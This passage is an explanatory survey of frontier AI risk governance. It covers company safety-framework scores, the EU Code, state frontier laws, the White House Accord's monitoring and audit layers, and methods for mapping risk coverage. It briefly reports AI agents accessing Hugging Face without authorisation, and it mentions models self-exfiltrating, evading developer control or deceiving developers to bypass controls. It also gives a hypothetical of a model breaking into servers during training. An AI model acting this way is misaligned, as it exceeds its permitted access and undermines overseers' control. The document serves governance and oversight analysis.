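The test of the novices is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Stelling and colleagues call the measure of capability a key risk indicator and the measure of the safeguards a key control indicator. The company has to connect the two by showing why a 99% filter keeps the risk below the level it accepted. It should also set the capability threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

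Any company that chooses a level of safeguard accepts some risk. If it never states how much, outsiders can't tell, and they have no limit to hold it to. The company could later lower the filter requirement to 95% and call that adequate too.

Some safeguards, such as filters, protect against customers who misuse the model, while others protect it from theft or stop it from copying itself out of the company's systems. If neither kind is enough for a very capable model, the company needs positive evidence that the model is safe. It can present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions.

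### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, along with the passage that earned it and a suggestion for improvement. For example, Anthropic got 75% on the criterion for an executive risk officer because its framework documented a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was 0%.

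Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria hold a field a few years old to practices that other industries developed over decades. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the graders. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

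Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. They calculated that an imaginary company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So a typical company could improve a lot by copying its competitors. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis the figures were 39% and 17%, so even the best commitments were weak, perhaps because the methods are immature. But no real company has shown that it can keep all these promises at once.

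Almost all companies were weak in three areas. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it accepts, and many thresholds contained words such as "severe" but no measurable condition. For loss of control, when people can no longer reliably monitor, correct or stop an AI system, the safeguards were mostly descriptions of research that companies hoped to do.

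The wording of a commitment matters as much to an auditor as its topic. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor cannot show that a company broke such a commitment, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause complies even if it never considers one.

The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether commitments were present, without judging how well the company designed them. Anthropic's overall score of 34% is therefore weak evidence of how safe its models were, though better evidence of how much an outsider could hold the company to.

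### Revisions since then

Anthropic has since replaced the framework that earned the top score with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version is a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

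The usual argument for such a condition is that a careful developer who stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about its competitors. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. They had also found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification.

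The rewrite may still help auditors because a Risk Report gives outside reviewers specific claims to check, as METR did with Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage. But if a reviewer finds that a claim is wrong, this no longer triggers the same promise to stop.

OpenAI's framework is also changing. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anyone who relies on the December 2025 scores should therefore check the framework's date as well as the company's name.

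### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

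Signatories must write a safety framework that meets criteria in the Code and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. This requirement addresses the near-zero scores on unidentified risks, at least on paper. For each risk, they evaluate the model, compare the result with risk levels they defined in advance, and explain in a report to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

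Outsiders take part mainly by testing the model. A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own testers, unless the model is similarly safe to another that has already gone through the process, or the signatory searched for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a lot while few qualified evaluators exist. A signatory reassesses its framework at least once a year and generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

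The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus delay for high-risk systems does not apply to these duties.

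The Code doesn't require an outside firm to audit the company as a whole. Independent evaluators test the model, and the AI Office judges whether the developer has met its obligations.

### Three state laws on one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. The résumé vendor is outside all three laws, even if its supplier is covered.

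A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. Before releasing a new model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

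| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026; registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
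| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer can comply by describing a modest arrangement. California's main sanction is a fine for companies that violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

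The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, and the highest state penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million. Bad publicity and the risk of losing customers may matter more to such a company than the fine.

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same narrow way. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

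In July 2026 a large number of AI agents accessed Hugging Face without authorisation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The intrusion alarmed the industry, but an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage falls below these limits and is not a catastrophe under these laws. The developer would still have to report it if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise the developer might have no duty to report it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, includes in its list of the state's remaining tasks making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

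The laws also regulate a company's internal use of a model less strictly than its release. The Illinois bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff does not have to produce the transparency report. It must still send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use directly, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

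### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year to assess whether they have substantially complied with the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. California passed two laws in 2026 on standards and registration for AI auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

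The Illinois auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but cannot make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require auditors to read these materials on its premises, without copying them or taking notes.

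The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes and explains each material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the people in charge of safety have real authority. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Illinois has partly settled the dispute between Manheim and Brundage over whether the public should see failures that a company has already fixed, because the report must describe deviations but the company makes the redactions.

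The auditor's findings depend on what the company wrote in its framework. Suppose the framework contains these two sentences: "We will not release a model above our biology threshold until our filters stop 99% of testers' attempts" and "We may consider delaying a release if new risks emerge." The auditor can check the promise about filters against the test records and the release date. No decision would contradict the sentence about delays, so the auditor cannot find a deviation from it. The Act requires companies to cover certain topics, so an auditor could report that a framework has no thresholds, but it lets companies decide how strict those thresholds are.

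The law therefore gives companies mixed incentives. A precise framework is easier to violate, so a company that expects an audit and a fine may prefer vague wording. But companies must publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so a developer that softens its wording will have to do so openly. Stelling and colleagues had complained about the lack of such records.

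An Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and the list of required contents does not include a new test of the model. An outside evaluator under the EU Code tests the model but need not examine whether executives overruled the safety team. A developer with European customers and $500 million in revenue may have to arrange both the audit and the evaluation, and the results of each could help with the other.

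Companies may struggle to find auditors by 2028. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience. The audit could also change before it starts, because the Act lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead if the state's emergency agency has designated it as substantially equivalent.

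### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and watches for models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
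2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

If a model tried to break into another company's servers during training, for example, the monitoring software should raise an alert and the internal team should check that someone acted on it. The external auditor might stage a similar attempt to see whether the alert goes off. The board committee would read about both and could ask why the model had network access.

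The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It does not specify who counts as independent, which methods an auditor should use, how often audits should happen, whether anyone outside the company will see the reports, or what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. An auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" also has to rely on the company's own account of what it intended, much as an Illinois auditor relies on the company's framework.

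Avani Desai, who heads the certifier Schellman, points to a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from a requirement for accredited auditors, but the question is fair because a signatory could hire a firm with no experience of frontier models and still say it has an external auditor.

The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement of 3 December, which said that by 31 December 2026 the signatories will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. These dates make the Accord easier to check,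 because by January an outsider can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and whom, though judging the auditor's work will take longer.

### Which risks the instruments reach

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended that frontier audits cover four categories of risk. *Intentional misuse* includes using a model for cyberattacks. *Unintended behaviour* includes errors that harm users or other people when the system is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal. *Information security* covers the theft of a model or of users' data. *Emergent social phenomena* include AI addiction and self-harm facilitated by chatbots. The table compares the typical company framework, the three state laws and the EU Code with these categories.

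| Risk category | Company frameworks | US state laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Covered for weapons and cyberattacks | Partial: weapons, but hardly cyberattacks that a person directs | Covered for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Unintended behaviour | Partial: loss of control, with few safeguards | Partial: loss of control and serious crimes by the model, above the damage threshold | Partial: loss of control, and other failures if they pose a systemic risk |
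| Information security | Partial: theft of the model | Partial: theft of unreleased models | Partial: theft of the model |
| Emergent social phenomena | Mostly empty | Empty | Partial: manipulation, and other harms if the developer identifies them as systemic |

Misuse has the best coverage, but the state laws count a cyberattack as a route to catastrophe only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid and directs every step itself, the attack doesn't meet that condition, even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. A developer's own framework may well cover such an attack.

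The instruments cover unintended behaviour only partly because they all concentrate on extreme cases. A model that often gives wrong drug doses could hurt many people, one at a time, without anyone losing control of it. Product or medical law may cover such errors, but the auditor of a frontier framework would probably have no criterion for them. Information security is also only partly covered, because the frameworks and laws aim to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the model and leave users' data to privacy law.

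The state-law cell for social phenomena is empty because of the words "single incident". Suppose 60 people harmed themselves over a year after long conversations with the same chatbot. The total exceeds the threshold of 50, but these are 60 separate incidents, and none involves a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control. Company frameworks have the same gap because they mostly start from a fixed list of catastrophic dangers. Signatories of the EU Code have more room to include such harms because they must look for further systemic risks, but the developer makes the initial judgement about which risks are systemic.

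The rules and commitments that followed the January proposal hardly change which risks are covered. Illinois kept the definition of catastrophic risk that California and New York use, so from 2028 its audits will give more assurance about the risks already in the state-law column without adding new ones. The White House Accord covers more unintended behaviour. Its signatories promise to monitor for models that access systems in unintended ways. The promise sets no minimum number of injuries, so it clearly covers an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The Accord adds nothing on addiction and self-harm. State legislatures are tackling some of these problems through separate laws on chatbots, which a frontier audit need not consider.

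### Voluntary commitments or legal duties

One argument for voluntary commitments is speed. The Accord's signatories gave themselves three months to hire an auditor, whereas the Illinois audit requirement starts about eighteen months after the law's signing. Companies can also revise a commitment as soon as they learn something new, while a detailed regulation may be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

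Legislators also lack reliable tests to write into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and how little agreement there is about the key risks. A law that prescribed today's tests could lock in poor ones. Voluntary practice lets companies try different methods. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires an outside auditor, others can no longer easily claim that doing so is impractical.

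Commitments can also be a step towards legislation. The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that already have auditors and board committees will spend less to comply with a legal duty, and may welcome one that also binds their competitors.

One argument against relying on voluntary commitments is that a company can withdraw them when they become expensive. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve, and within months it removed an unconditional promise to pause. A fine for breaking a framework would not have prevented this, because a company can change the framework first. A legal duty to pause would have, but no instrument in force contains a simple one.

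Secrecy is a further problem. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August on objections to the federal government's handling of its frontier AI rules. Companies cannot follow rules they have not seen, and independent auditors cannot use them as criteria. The Accord has a similar weakness. It imposes no duty to publish, so the public may have to take a company's word that its audit went well. It also binds only six companies, while the state laws apply to any developer above the thresholds.

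Voluntary commitments may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. A company that advertises safety controls it does not have could be deceiving its customers, even if no law requires those controls. Enforcement would help most where the promise was specific, and the FTC can act only after it learns of the deception.

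California has chosen a middle course, which *Trust but Verify* sums up in its title. The state lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that government can check it. This is partly meant to help legislators decide when to regulate, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. On this reasoning, SB 53 is worth having even though its fines are small. Its weakness is that the state has to do the checking, and according to Carnegie, California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Illinois has moved much of that work to auditors whom the developers pay.

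Company-written frameworks, a legal duty to follow them and an annual audit seem stronger together than any of the three alone, provided that the frameworks contain criteria an auditor can apply. The state laws require only that thresholds exist, while the EU Code also prescribes how a company must set them. A minimum standard for the thresholds would close more of the gap than another layer of auditors.

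Congress could still overturn the state approach. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). If it passed in that form, it could suspend much of the three laws, possibly before the first Illinois audit. Technology companies complain about the cost of conflicting state rules, and some state legislators would also prefer a strong federal law. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker, who signed SB 315, has asked the newly elected Democratic Congress for federal requirements on risk assessment, testing and monitoring that build on the state laws without overriding them. It is uncertain whether Trump would sign such a bill. His administration's Super Intelligence Force,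 a group of senior officials that he announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by around the start of February 2027.

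## Measuring which risks a framework covers

Two careful readers of the same framework can disagree about whether it covers loss of control "partly" or "hardly at all". A mapping study makes such judgements repeatable. Raters score the framework against every entry on a published list of risks, under a written rule, so that other people can redo the work and dispute particular scores. It takes seven steps:

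1. Choose a risk taxonomy, an organised list of risks against which to compare the framework.
2. Fix the unit that gets a score, such as a document, a clause or a test question.
3. Write a rubric that defines each score.
4. Have two people score every unit without consulting each other.
5. Calculate how far they agree beyond chance, and settle the disagreements.
6. Report breadth (how often the risks come up) separately from depth (how often the text treats them in detail).
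7. For each risk, look for a test that an auditor could run.

Scoring a framework's text shows which risks it mentions and, if the rubric is strict enough, which it requires to be addressed. Checking whether it includes tests for a risk shows whether an auditor could gather evidence on that risk. Only audit reports show whether auditors gather that evidence.

### Choosing the list

Several recent mapping studies use the MIT AI Risk Repository as their list of risks. Slattery and colleagues built this database from 74 existing AI risk taxonomies. It holds more than 1,700 risks in 7 domains, which range from discrimination and misinformation to misuse and the failures of AI systems themselves. The domains are divided into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and "overreliance and unsafe use". The repository also classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system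 causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

With 1,700 risks from 74 sources, the average source framework contributes about 23 entries, or little more than 1% of the database. Many entries repeat one another in different words, so the average source covers a larger share of the 24 subdomains, but it would still miss at least one even if each of its entries fell in a different subdomain.

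*Unmitigated?* (2026), which scores the documents of large companies, adopted the MIT list because it was the most comprehensive synthesis available and its subdomains are meant to cover every risk without overlapping, though in practice they do overlap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a check in which a language model sorted the repository's risks into the seven domains and matched the human coding 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were not clear errors. For example, one entry covered the spread of false information, discrimination and privacy leaks through AI-generated content. The model filed it under misinformation, and the human coders filed it under discrimination and toxicity. Raters need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to allow a passage several labels, as *Unmitigated?* does.

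The 1,700 individual entries are poorly suited to scoring frameworks because, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, they mix causes, such as a development team that lacks diversity, with the harms that may follow, such as discriminatory outcomes. Most mapping work therefore uses the 24 subdomains.

The length of the list also affects the result. Almost any framework will address all five principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but hardly any will address all 314 risk types in the AIR 2024 taxonomy. Even a list of 24 subdomains can be too coarse to show a gap. For example, "loss of human agency and autonomy" would cover both the recruiters who lose the ability to judge a résumé and companies that hand key decisions to software. A framework that requires a person to sign off every rejection would count as covering that subdomain without doing anything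 about recruiters' skills.

### Units, scores and raters

Researchers have divided legal texts into very different units. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) splits the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores 684 federal documents, some of which are single sections of a longer act. One sentence on privacy is enough for a whole act to count as mentioning privacy, but if the act is scored clause by clause, that sentence counts in only one clause among many. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts divided in the same way.

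Hung and colleagues used a rubric with three scores for each risk:

| Score | Label | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No mention of the risk |
| 2 | Minimal | A brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures |
| 3 | Good | Measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

Under another rule, raters give no credit for general discussion. For example, a document that sets up a governance committee does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how such a committee might fail.

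A score of 2 means roughly that the document names the risk. A score of 3 is closer to a requirement, but a detailed recommendation can receive it as easily as a binding duty. Anyone who adapts the rubric for audit frameworks should add a fourth score for text that an auditor can judge as met or not met.

Raters also need a rule for scoring catch-all duties. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, without listing those risks. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise requires a company to assess its own risks. A strict rater would give both a 1 for most of the 24 subdomains, while a generous rater would give both a 3 for all of them. Neither score would help a reader find gaps. With a separate mark, such as "left to the company", readers would know to check which risks the company chose to address.

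Once two people have scored the same text, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of matching scores, but it flatters raters when most answers are the same. Suppose that each of two raters decides that a framework mentions 8 of 24 risks, and that their answers match on 20 of the 24. Raters who picked 8 risks at random would match about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, takes this into account:

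kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.833 − 0.556) ÷ (1 − 0.556), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each rater instead finds only one mention, each for a different risk, their answers match on 22 of 24 risks, or 92%. Kappa is then slightly below zero, because they do not agree on any risk that the framework mentions.

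In the EU AI Act study, agreement depended heavily on which raters were compared. Four people classified all 87 requirements, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Raters 3 and 4 agreed at 0.77 or better in every category, while rater 2 often differed from both. With only raters 3 and 4, the classification would have looked very reliable. Two raters who agree may still both be wrong, because high agreement only shows that they read the rule the same way.

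Researchers increasingly use language models to rate documents, because having people read a thousand documents twice takes too long. The labels that Hung and colleagues used come from the MIT AI Governance Mapping project. Its team compared several models with expert reviewers on six documents, then used the best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 1,000 documents. Six documents are a weak basis for judging how the model handles 24 risks, some of which may not appear in any of the six. In *Unmitigated?*, a person reviewed the model's labels for every company, using the quotations the model had given as evidence. This review should catch wrong labels but is less likely to catch passages the model missed.

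### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

The documents that Hung and colleagues scored come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology runs. They include both enacted and proposed measures whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The two measures of coverage are simple:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684

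depth = documents with good coverage of the risk ÷ documents that mention it

The table gives the results for ten of the 24 subdomains.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
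| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

No subdomain reaches a depth of 50%. Across all 24, the documents contain 2,628 mentions of a risk, an average of fewer than four subdomains per document, and only 796 of those mentions (about 30%) earn the top score. Five out of six documents that mention a race between AI developers offer little detail about it, so counting mentions alone would exaggerate how much attention the federal government pays to that risk.

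Depth is also misleading without the counts. Toxic content has twice the depth of system security, but only 17 documents treat it in detail, compared with 73 for security. Nine documents cover interactions between AI systems, so adding one detailed bill would nearly double that risk's depth.

The study's appendix mistakenly swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. Before relying on either count, anyone reusing the data should check which definition the model had when it assigned the labels.

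### Comparing coverage with expert concern

A low count might be reasonable if the risk is small. To check this, Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The MIT team surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and at least 60% equaled it.

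The comparison needs two numbers on the same scale from 0 to 1. One is the expert rating, minus 1 and divided by 4. The other is the sector's share of attention, which is the proportion of documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. Subtracting gives the "attention divergence":

divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share

For fraud in the finance sector, the experts' median rating was 5, so the first term is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. About 32 of the 160 documents that mention fraud (20%) also mention finance. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, which is close to the maximum.

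The figure would fall to zero only if all 160 documents mentioned finance. A bill against fake sexual images, which the MIT list also places under this heading, has no reason to mention banks. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes most scores positive, because experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and few documents discuss many sectors. They ask readers to use the scores to rank sectors, not to estimate the size of any gap.

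A second version of the score also takes depth into account. It replaces the sector share with the square root of share times depth, after adjusting depth so that it never falls below 0.1:

coverage = √(sector share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth))

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the documents on fraud and finance covered the subject well. The adjusted depth would be 0.37, the coverage √(0.20 × 0.37) = 0.27, and the divergence 0.73. Adding depth to the formula can lower the divergence even though 70% of the documents treat the subject briefly, because the square root gives a value between the share and the depth, and here the depth is higher. The difference between a sector's two scores therefore does not measure how shallow its coverage is.

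Hung and colleagues score each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to large divergences. With only two risks, a sector with divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.40, while one with 0.8 and 0 would score 0.57, although both average 0.4. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that receives far more attention than its rating suggests could get a high score too.

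Finance and insurance had the largest divergence, with health care close behind once depth was included. Experts gave finance the top rating on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any risk domain mention it. Public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every domain, although experts rated it less vulnerable to most risks. The order of the sectors changed little when the researchers halved the minimum depth or left out AI welfare, a subdomain that none of the 684 documents mentions.

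The result justifies a closer look at finance, but it is weak evidence that finance is under-regulated. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that never mention AI, and banks, insurers and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated organisations in the country. State laws are missing too. Every document also counts equally, so a section of a flood-forecasting act that lists AI as a possible research priority counts as much as a major executive order.

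### How the scoring rule changes the result

Most framework comparisons start from one taxonomy and check which outside frameworks recognise its categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did this for their own Eticas taxonomy and 18 frameworks, but they noticed that this method cannot reveal risks missing from the taxonomy, because those risks have no row in the table. So they also looked in their taxonomy for each of NIST's twelve generative AI risk areas, a short, closed list that Eticas did not write.

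Seven areas had direct matches, four had partial matches, and intellectual property had no match. The percentage covered depends on how much a partial match counts.

| Rule | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct matches count | 7 ÷ 12 | 58% |
| A partial match counts half | (7 + 2) ÷ 12 | 75% |
| A partial match counts fully | 11 ÷ 12 | 92% |

All three figures are accurate, so a vendor could advertise "92% coverage" while a critic reported 58%. A reader who sees only a percentage should ask for the rule and the three counts behind it.

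Galdon Clavell and colleagues scored their own taxonomy, with their own auditors deciding which matches were direct, and Eticas sells audits that use it. If an outside rater downgraded two of the seven direct matches to partial, the strict figure would fall to 42% while the generous one stayed at 92%, so a second, independent rater matters most for the strict figure. They did report the missing area plainly, arguing that a system audit can test whether a model leaks confidential material but cannot settle copyright or patent questions.

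Their comparison with the 18 frameworks uses a more generous rule, giving a framework the top mark for a whole category if it closely matches even one subcategory. Deciding between a weak match and no match also takes judgement. The comparison shows no link between environmental impact and ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard has a clause on climate change. That is defensible because the clause is about the organisation, not the energy its models use, but another rater could reasonably have recorded a weak match.

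### A percentage without an outside list

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". To identify risks, five researchers read the NIST framework, ALTAI and the UK data-protection toolkit line by line, and recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. For example, they objected that the UK toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but doesn't require it, and that the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The percentage is not a coverage score, because the researchers did not compare the framework with an independent list of security risks.

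They found 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They scored each concern from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for severity, then multiplied the two scores. The 69.23% is the share of the NIST concerns that they rated high or extremely high, so it would be better described as the share of the weaknesses they found in the text that they rated serious.

A low number of concerns can mean that a framework is sound or that it contains almost nothing on security, which would give reviewers little to object to. The NIST framework's 78 concerns may partly reflect its greater length and detail.

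The review also gives conflicting numbers for the NIST framework. The 69.23% share equals 54 of the 78 concerns, but the counts by severity add up to 49 (62.8%), and the discussion section gives 56.41%, or 44. One table also swaps the rows for the NIST framework and ALTAI. Whichever figure is right, the reviewers considered more than half of the concerns serious, but the result is too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

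The researchers were more careful in reading the texts than in their arithmetic. Their agreement on whether a passage raised a concern was 0.84 or higher for all three texts, on a statistic similar to kappa. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the most serious, and the team dropped any that fewer than three of the experts accepted. The experts also corrected the researchers' view that an auditor couldn't enforce the toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer. They pointed out that a company can document the consultation and an auditor can read the record.

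The reviewers acknowledge that they did not estimate how many weaknesses they missed, that their severity ratings are subjective, and that they judged each framework as if a company used nothing else. A company that combines the toolkit with an ordinary security standard may have closed many of the gaps. The reviewers finished reading the frameworks in May 2024, so an auditor should check each concern against the framework's current text.

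### Looking for a test

The last step is to check how well existing tests cover the framework's risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) does this for the EU Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The paper examines how many questions in well-known public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, address each capability and propensity.

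The researchers chose five benchmarks from those that five leading developers cite in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, and the researchers then used it to label all the questions.

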